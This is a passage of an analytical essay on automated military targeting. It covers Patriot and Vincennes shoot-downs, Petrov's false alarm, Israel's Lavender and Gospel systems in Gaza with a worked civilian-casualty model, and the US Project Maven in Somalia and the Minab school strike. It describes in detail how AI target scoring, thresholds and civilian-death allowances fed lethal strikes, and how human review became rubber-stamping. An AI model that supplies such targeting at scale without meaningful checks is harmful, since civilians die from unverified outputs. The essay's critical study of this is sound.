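The ship's displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens the captain used did not show altitude, and Crowe recommended that they show whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew, though it faulted the adviser for not verifying what he told the captain. The American investigators also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly so close to the fighting. They were judging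 their own navy and had no wreckage or flight recorder from Iran.

### Petrov

Stanislav Petrov faced a false alarm with much higher stakes shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, while commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American nuclear missile, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) say the likely cause was sunlight. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile field lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite, and the reflections looked like hot rocket exhaust.

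Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Chatham House, he later put the odds at "50/50", but he had several reasons to doubt the alarm. Neither radar nor telescopes confirmed the launches. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability grade, which made him suspicious because he did not think the warning could be that reliable. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

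In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Pavel Podvig praises Stanislav Petrov's judgement but doubts the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war. At least three more levels of command had to assess the warning, and Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching. On a satellite alarm alone, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, which would still have been dangerous in a very tense year.

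### Whether a human in the loop is enough

All four cases had a human in the loop in some sense, and people died in three of them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, the Vincennes crew misread correct data, and Petrov overruled a false warning. A rule requiring a person's approval would not have prevented the airliner's destruction, because Rogers turned the firing key himself. It probably would not have prevented the Tornado's either, since the British account describes the Patriot crew deciding to fire. The F/A-18 is the best case for the rule because, if Hawley is right, White would have survived if the system had needed a clear order to fire.

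Petrov did better partly because he could check the warning against sources other than the satellites, such as radar and his own idea of how a war would start. He also knew that the warning system was unreliable, and nothing would launch if he hesitated. The Patriot crews had little information except what their system gave them, and believed that hesitating could kill them.

A human veto helps only if the operator can tell the machine's mistakes from its successes, which takes time, practice with false alarms and a second source of information. The Patriot's targets in 2003 included nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so operators who cancelled shots at random would have stopped four or five necessary shots for every aircraft they saved. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined the term and that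 in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, so the checks should come before the contract. The Patriot case only partly supports this. The all-or-nothing automatic mode was a design choice, but commanders decided much later how to train the crews, whether to send a battery out without its communications equipment and when to put the launchers on standby.

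Adding more human control can also weaken a defence. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of use, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. He still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking every shot. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore still good advice when that person has the time and knowledge to disagree, but it is a poor safeguard for a decision that takes seconds.

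Friendly fire has continued. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that an American cruiser had apparently shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters during an Iranian attack. All the crew ejected safely in both incidents, and neither source established whether automation was to blame.

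Even a person with good reasons to disagree with an automated system needs superiors who will tolerate the disagreement. The Soviet authorities investigated Petrov, who believed they wanted a scapegoat. He later said that if they had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the people who had built the system.

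## How Israeli commanders used AI to select targets in Gaza

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at them. Some Israeli intelligence officers selecting targets in Gaza reported spending 20 seconds on each name, even though they were mostly looking for people at home. Their commanders pressed them to work quickly. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with one of the deadliest bombing campaigns of this century.

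Much of the public evidence about AI's role in selecting targets in Gaza comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) drew on seven current and former intelligence staff. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six officers who had used AI targeting systems during the war.

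### Buildings, people and homes

The officers described three main systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and a program called Where's Daddy? signals when a listed person has come home. The army also had software for planning the strikes, including Fire Factory, which was first used in combat in 2021, according to Sylvia (2025).

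Gospel produced targets faster than people could. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in December 2024, quotes a former military leader who said image recognition had cut a week's work on satellite photographs to 30 minutes. But an internal audit found that some of the army's Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang, and one tool did worse than a human officer.

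The number of targets mattered because the Israeli air force had run out of them in earlier wars. +972 Magazine reports that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. In 2023, it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day.

### From a score to a strike

According to Abraham, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The program learned from files on known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for similar people. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, built Lavender. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had described such a machine in a book. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though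 many civilians also change phones and move house during a war.

The Lavender program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential target. An officer then checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to his voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the program had made a mistake. The check could not catch a civilian man marked in error, such as a son or brother now using a militant's phone. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

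Officers next entered the name into Where's Daddy? or a similar program, which tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family's house. Other software estimated how many civilians were inside. It reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left, so if half had left, the software counted a house of ten people as having five. If the estimate was within the permitted number of civilian deaths, the air force could bomb the house. It attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which were cheaper and often destroyed the whole building.

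The bomb sometimes fell hours after the alert. One officer recalled that the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The officers said the army had stopped checking who died in strikes on junior targets, so it had no good way to find out how often it bombed a house after the target had left.

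### What the commanders set

Nobody has published the cut-off score, and it seems to have changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, which would have made the program more likely to mark people like them.

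About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army accepted the error rate of about 10 per cent and let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The sample was large enough, since chance alone would shift a result from 300 names by only three or four percentage points. But the result applied to one cut-off and one definition of an operative, and commanders kept changing both. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would wrongly include about 3,700 men.

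B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". By his account, the army had told officers they didn't need to check further, so they were not solely to blame for what sounds like automation bias.

The last setting was how many civilians officers were allowed to kill along with the target. Abraham's sources put it at 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, and at more than 100 for some senior commanders. General Peter Gersten said that in the American campaign against Islamic State, the figure for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of U.S. Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

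Junior personnel made some important decisions. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought it had been a serious decision to leave to someone of his rank.

### A worked example

Suppose the air force bombs n homes, a share p of the men it is aiming at really are militants, and each bomb kills b other people, all civilians. The expected number of civilian deaths is

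n × (b + 1 − p)

because a man marked by mistake is a civilian too. The cut-off changes n and p. The allowance changes b, and it also changes n, because it decides which homes officers may bomb at all.

The example below uses the reported accuracy of 90 per cent and allowances of 5 and 20. The other inputs are assumptions, since nobody has published how many names each cut-off produced. A high cut-off gives 1,000 names, and a lower one adds another 1,000, of whom 70 per cent are militants. Half the men in each group live with four civilians and half with ten, a number one of the officers Abraham interviewed used as an illustration. The example also assumes that every man is at home, that each bomb kills everyone in the house, and that the army has counted the residents correctly.

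| Cut-off | Civilian deaths allowed per strike | Homes bombed | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 500 | 450 | 2,050 |
| High | 20 | 1,000 | 900 | 7,100 |
| Low | 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Low | 20 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 14,400 |

Raising the allowance from 5 to 20 doubles militant deaths but more than triples civilian deaths, because officers can then bomb houses with more people inside. B. said that when the allowance dropped to 5, attacking became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Lowering the cut-off roughly doubles both militant and civilian deaths. With both changes together, civilian deaths rise sevenfold and militant deaths less than fourfold.

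With the low cut-off and the allowance of 20, Lavender wrongly marks 400 of the men. Bombing them also kills 2,800 people who live with them, so mistaken identity accounts for 3,200 of the 14,400 civilian deaths. The other 11,200 civilians die in strikes on men whom Lavender identified correctly.

### The military's reply

The IDF (2024) rejects this account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage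 and civilian harm for each strike, and the IDF says the tools reduce mistakes.

The military also blames Hamas for fighting from among civilians, and Abraham's sources partly agreed. International law allows an attack that will kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and it sets no numerical limit. Some supporters argue that speed saves lives. Fourteen months into the war, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties.

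Much of the IDF's reply concerns what its regulations require, while the officers described what their units did, so both accounts could be largely true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that in both accounts a machine analyzes the data first, and that they differ on how much vetting follows.

The IDF told the Guardian, in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to accept given footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, but three people later told the Washington Post that Lavender gave such scores.

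### What later reporting changed

Evidence beyond Abraham's six sources is strongest on how many civilians officers were allowed to endanger. Kingsley (2024) led a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, that drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. An order the next day capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and the army removed the cap two days later. The reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their contents, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed.

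Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian casualties, documented 136 strikes in Gaza in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. According to Kingsley, that was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

The accounts still differ on some details. B. remembered a limit of 15 civilians in the first week, which then fell to five and rose again, whereas Kingsley reports a limit of 20 from the first day. On 5 November the army began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The timing of Lavender's use is also unclear. Abraham's sources said the army approved the use of its lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it, mainly to save bombs.

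At least eight officers later told the New York Times that checking varied between units, so the 20-second check was not universal. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing by Lavender was enough, though the military says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on that alone. The Washington Post found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, then cut this to one at the start of the war, and some poorly trained soldiers used none. These investigations may have shared some sources, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

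The estimates of civilians in each house look less accurate in Kingsley's reporting than in Abraham's. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about the method, which depended on counting active phones across a neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, after a network failure had cut off phones across Gaza, the air force bombed a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. The target was a tunnel, not someone on Lavender's list, but the strike suggests how far wrong the estimates could be. American special operations officers began warning the Israelis about the method that month.

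In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considered active militants. As of May, the list marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead. "At least" is too strong, because intelligence sources said the list omitted fighters whom the army had killed but not identified. Including them would lower the civilian share, although including uncounted civilian bodies would raise it. The military did not dispute the findings at first, then called them incorrect three weeks later. The figure covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it cannot be used to work out Lavender's error rate. None of these investigations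 established how many people died in strikes on men whom Lavender had marked.

### Software, permissions or volume

People chose Lavender's cut-off, the bombs and the practice of attacking men at home with their families. In the worked example, an allowance of five would have prevented 10,200 of the 14,400 civilian deaths, while a program that never marked the wrong man would have prevented 3,200. Some critics put much of the blame on the software, which will mark some civilians because it infers membership of an armed group from phone habits. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law.

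The order allowing 20 deaths went out within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the army approved Lavender's lists. Half of the 2,687 targets the air force bombed in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, meaning high-rises and public buildings. The army did not need to rate individuals to put pressure on civilians, which former intelligence staff told +972 Magazine was the main purpose of hitting such buildings.

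Senior officers set the allowance deliberately, and a senior officer told the New York Times that they loosened the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat. That belief is a serious reason to attack fighters who were still advancing, but a much weaker reason to bomb a junior militant at home with ten relatives. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army cannot fix a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. If units used a fixed number to save time and accepted a known error rate without checking names, which the IDF denies, their conduct was at least reckless and therefore misuse.

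Permission to bomb junior militants would have had much less effect without a way to find them. According to a +972 Magazine report summarised by Anadolu Agency (2026), the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the Israeli cabinet two days into the war that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to flatten the buildings. If the report is accurate, the need for approved targets was still slowing the bombing, and software that supplied more of them could weaken that restraint without anyone abolishing the rule. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

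The exchange can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government in that mood might have bombed even less selectively without the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the army could have used the same tools in a slower campaign, with a high cut-off and real checks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used them more for speed than for accuracy. The permissions and the volume of targets together did the most damage, and commanders were responsible for both.

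Human approval of each target did little to slow the bombing. Abraham's sources attributed the slowdown to American pressure and the need to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. They also said that the tracking programs worked less well once most homes were damaged or destroyed and most people had fled. By the end of 2024, a military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. Kingsley knew of only two officers the army had fired over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had faced charges.

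## The American Maven targeting system from Somalia to Minab

Under Project Maven, the American military sent AI for finding targets to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, almost six years before Israeli officers began working through Lavender's lists. Most of the evidence about its effect on civilians comes from Somalia and from Minab, a city in southern Iran where American missiles destroyed a primary school on 28 February 2026. For Somalia, there are counts of strikes and deaths before and after Maven arrived, but little evidence about how the military chose any one target. Reporters have traced many of the mistakes behind the Minab strike, but the Pentagon has not published its own findings.

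### From drone video to target list

One main part of Maven is computer vision software, which picks out objects in pictures. As Shabibi explains in *Maven's dawn* (2026), contractors trained it on huge numbers of images and drone videos to find people and vehicles in new footage. The other main part is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports on one screen. Officers can use it to follow a vehicle, study who comes and goes at a building and decide what to propose as a target. Maven is a decision-support system, so a commander still has to order the attack.

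Google was the military's first technology partner on Maven. It pulled out in 2018 after protests about its involvement in AI targeting, and the programme continued with Palantir in its place.

Accounts differ on what Claude did within Maven during the war on Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an analyst has looked into it. But an analyst who receives something already described as a target may not examine it very carefully.

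Maven recognised tanks less reliably than soldiers did, and at least its early versions also did badly in unfamiliar places. The first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). A figure of 30 per cent could mean that the software missed seven vehicles in ten, or that seven in ten of its detections were wrong. The published figures don't show which problem Maven had, and the difference matters because missed vehicles make a tool useless, while false detections can get people killed. The figures also describe software from around 2017, so they are a poor guide to the version that Central Command used in 2026.

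Even perfect object recognition would not show a commander who is in a vehicle. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and said the three had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat was telling the truth, the fatal mistake was about what the men were doing there, which object recognition does not determine.

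Maven's clearest advantage over people is speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That is more than twice the daily rate of the Israeli air force in the first five weeks in Gaza. Officers may have had more than 86 seconds to consider each target, because staff usually prepare the opening strikes of a war in advance, and The Decoder notes that Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation. How long it spent on each one is not public. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, while the arrangements for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

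### Somalia before and after

Shabibi looked for Maven's effects in Somalia in a study that Airwars published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. American forces had been fighting Al Shabaab and other insurgents there for more than a decade. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Contractors had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so if the early software worked well anywhere, it should have worked well there.

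The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to the United States. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny's summary.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
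| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the old average rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The rise in the last row of the table, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weaker evidence than it looks. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the risk to civilians in each strike had not changed.

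A change of policy, unlike chance, might explain why the number of strikes more than doubled. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it relied more on private contractors. These changes could have produced more strikes, and more dangerous ones, without any AI.

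The comparison is even harder because the period before Maven includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing only those last nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative because the same rules applied throughout, but it would leave very few strikes to count.

The counts are probably more reliable than the official ones. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Yet its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The Intercept (2019) noted that some experts suspected looser targeting standards had also led the military to count dead civilians as combatants. However, Airwars depends on local reports, and closer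 attention to Somalia after 2017 may have revealed more deaths.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who promote AI targeting as a way to protect civilians. But the data cannot rule out that Maven helped, since even more people might have died under the looser rules without it. The rise in strikes fits the programme's purpose of finding more targets faster, and on these figures that matters more than any change in accuracy. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, though doing so could settle much of the question.

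Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia, where the military tested the system, was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there, though this describes the risks to the military, not to Somalis.

### An old label in Minab

The school in Minab shared a block with the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on its asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink, and it had had an online presence for years. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the military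 installation, and officers at Central Command used that label when they drew up coordinates for the strike.

In 2019 one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database entry.

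The military's satellite images of the site were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the building had become a school, and anyone who studied them closely with an open mind had a good chance of seeing a playground where the database listed a naval facility. The lack of a careful look was therefore a more important cause than the age of the images, which many accounts cite.

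Some of the reasons for this neglect were institutional. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy was not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and countries such as China and North Korea. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

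Senior officers seem to have known about the general problem. According to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, CNN cited three sources in July 2026 who said senior military officials had received messages that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The sources believed that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings, as described, concerned the target data in general, and none of the sources is reported as saying that anyone told commanders about the school.

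Vetting by intelligence staff was optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. The military had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians, and officials involved in the Pentagon's review counted those cuts among the causes, according to Bloomberg's investigation.

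The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that only the United States is known to have used in this war. The school had just announced that morning that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Iranian officials counted three missiles. Just Security asks whether anyone reconsidered after the first hit, since the principal was reportedly moving pupils to a prayer room and telephoning parents when the next missile struck. If the teacher's timing is right, the second missile was already well on its way when the first one hit, so the decision to use more than one missile on the building probably came before the attack.

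### Counting the dead

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, put the death toll at 156 or more, as YAC News reported in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). About 120 were children. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

Higher figures come mostly from the first days. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, which some later accounts changed to 168 children plus 14 adults. The remains were badly damaged, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first. After DNA tests, Minab's prosecutor revised the total in April to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the pharmacy next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars adds a name to its minimum only when it finds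 a source other than the government, so its list and the prosecutor's overlap but don't match exactly. A difference of one or two deaths is no reason to doubt either count.

### What the software contributed

In the weeks after the strike, officials played down the role of AI. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. According to Just Security, investigators were considering whether the mistake came from human analysts, an AI-assisted mapping system or both, though officials had called an AI cause unlikely.

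The emphasis had changed by September, when Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports these findings, but the headline overstates them. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI alongside old intelligence and images.

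The earlier and later accounts can both be right. The label was out of date before Project Maven existed, so Maven did not create the error, but it may well have passed it on. Just Security warns that software that takes in old target codes without verifying them can give them a "false aura of analytical confidence". Erfan writes that the military relied on the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. In that time, an analyst might have opened a recent picture or looked the building up online. Automation bias, which had contributed to the Patriot shoot-downs in 2003, would make officers less likely to make such checks once a building had appeared on the screen as a target.

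The public still does not know whether Maven recommended the school, ranked it or simply displayed what the database contained. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir sells the system, and a lack of evidence counts for little while the main investigation is secret, but the claim is consistent with what has come out. The company's spokesperson has also defended Maven as critical to protecting civilians in war. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over its contract terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

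The United States has made this kind of mistake without AI, which is the best reason to doubt that AI was essential. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Hurried staff with a long target list could likewise have relied on an old label and destroyed the school in Minab. However, if staff had had to prepare every target by hand, the list might have been shorter and might not have included a low-priority former naval building. The Somalia figures suggest the same effect of volume, but there is no direct evidence of it for Minab.

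### War crime or dereliction of duty

In September 2026, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. The finding covered the school strike and a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where 22 people died and for which Central Command denies responsibility. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from the attack on the base next door. The report is not legally binding. The investigators had written to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

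The White House dismissed the mission's parent body as unserious and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as the Associated Press reported it, included another explanation of how the school came to be hit.

Working from preliminary facts, Just Security's lawyers argue more cautiously that the strike probably broke the law of war in two ways. First, a school is a civilian object however it is labeled in a database, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief about a target can satisfy the rule against attacking civilian objects. Second, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and it is difficult to see how they did so for a fixed building whose use as a school was visible in commercial satellite images.

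A war crime generally requires more than a breach of the law. The lawyers considered the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects and thought an error from an old database fell well short of it, because nobody in the chain seems to have known the building was a school. The UN mission named a different crime, launching an indiscriminate attack, and applied the "reasonable grounds" standard, which is much lower than a criminal court would require. The two conclusions therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what particular people knew.

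Just Security doubted that commanders could be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them of the wrong label. The warnings that CNN reported probably aren't specific enough if they said only that the data was old. The lawyers thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. It requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out.

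Even that charge requires an individual defendant, and the targeting process divides the work among many people. The intelligence agency supplied the label, officers at Central Command turned it into coordinates, a military lawyer would normally review the file, and a commander approved the strike. A lawyer who sees only the file cannot tell that it is wrong. Everyone in the chain could reasonably have assumed that someone else had looked at the building.

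### An investigation without a published result

An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. President Trump nevertheless first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, though investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

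An independent investigation delivered its findings to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official blamed the later delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged only that the strike on the school "correlated" with an American missile. In July, CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed a related review of the intelligence (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

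Central Command has apparently not announced any change in how it checks old targets. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon unveiled a new programme for AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. Some targeting experts hope that more automation will help, for example by comparing each entry in the target database with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This check is cheap and would probably have caught the school, which was in public mapping data. But it would work only if somebody had the time to examine the mismatches and the authority to delay a strike, and at Minab repeated human warnings about the data had not been enough.

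Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. Software that speeds up target selection is most attractive to militaries that lack targeting specialists, but those militaries are also the least able to check its results.

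### What the controllers chose

Nobody has produced evidence that an American commander wanted to hit a school. In that respect, the Minab strike differs from the Gaza strikes in which Israeli officers knowingly accepted the deaths of a militant's family. If the Minab strike was misuse, it was reckless rather than deliberate, and whether it was reckless depends on what the people in charge knew.

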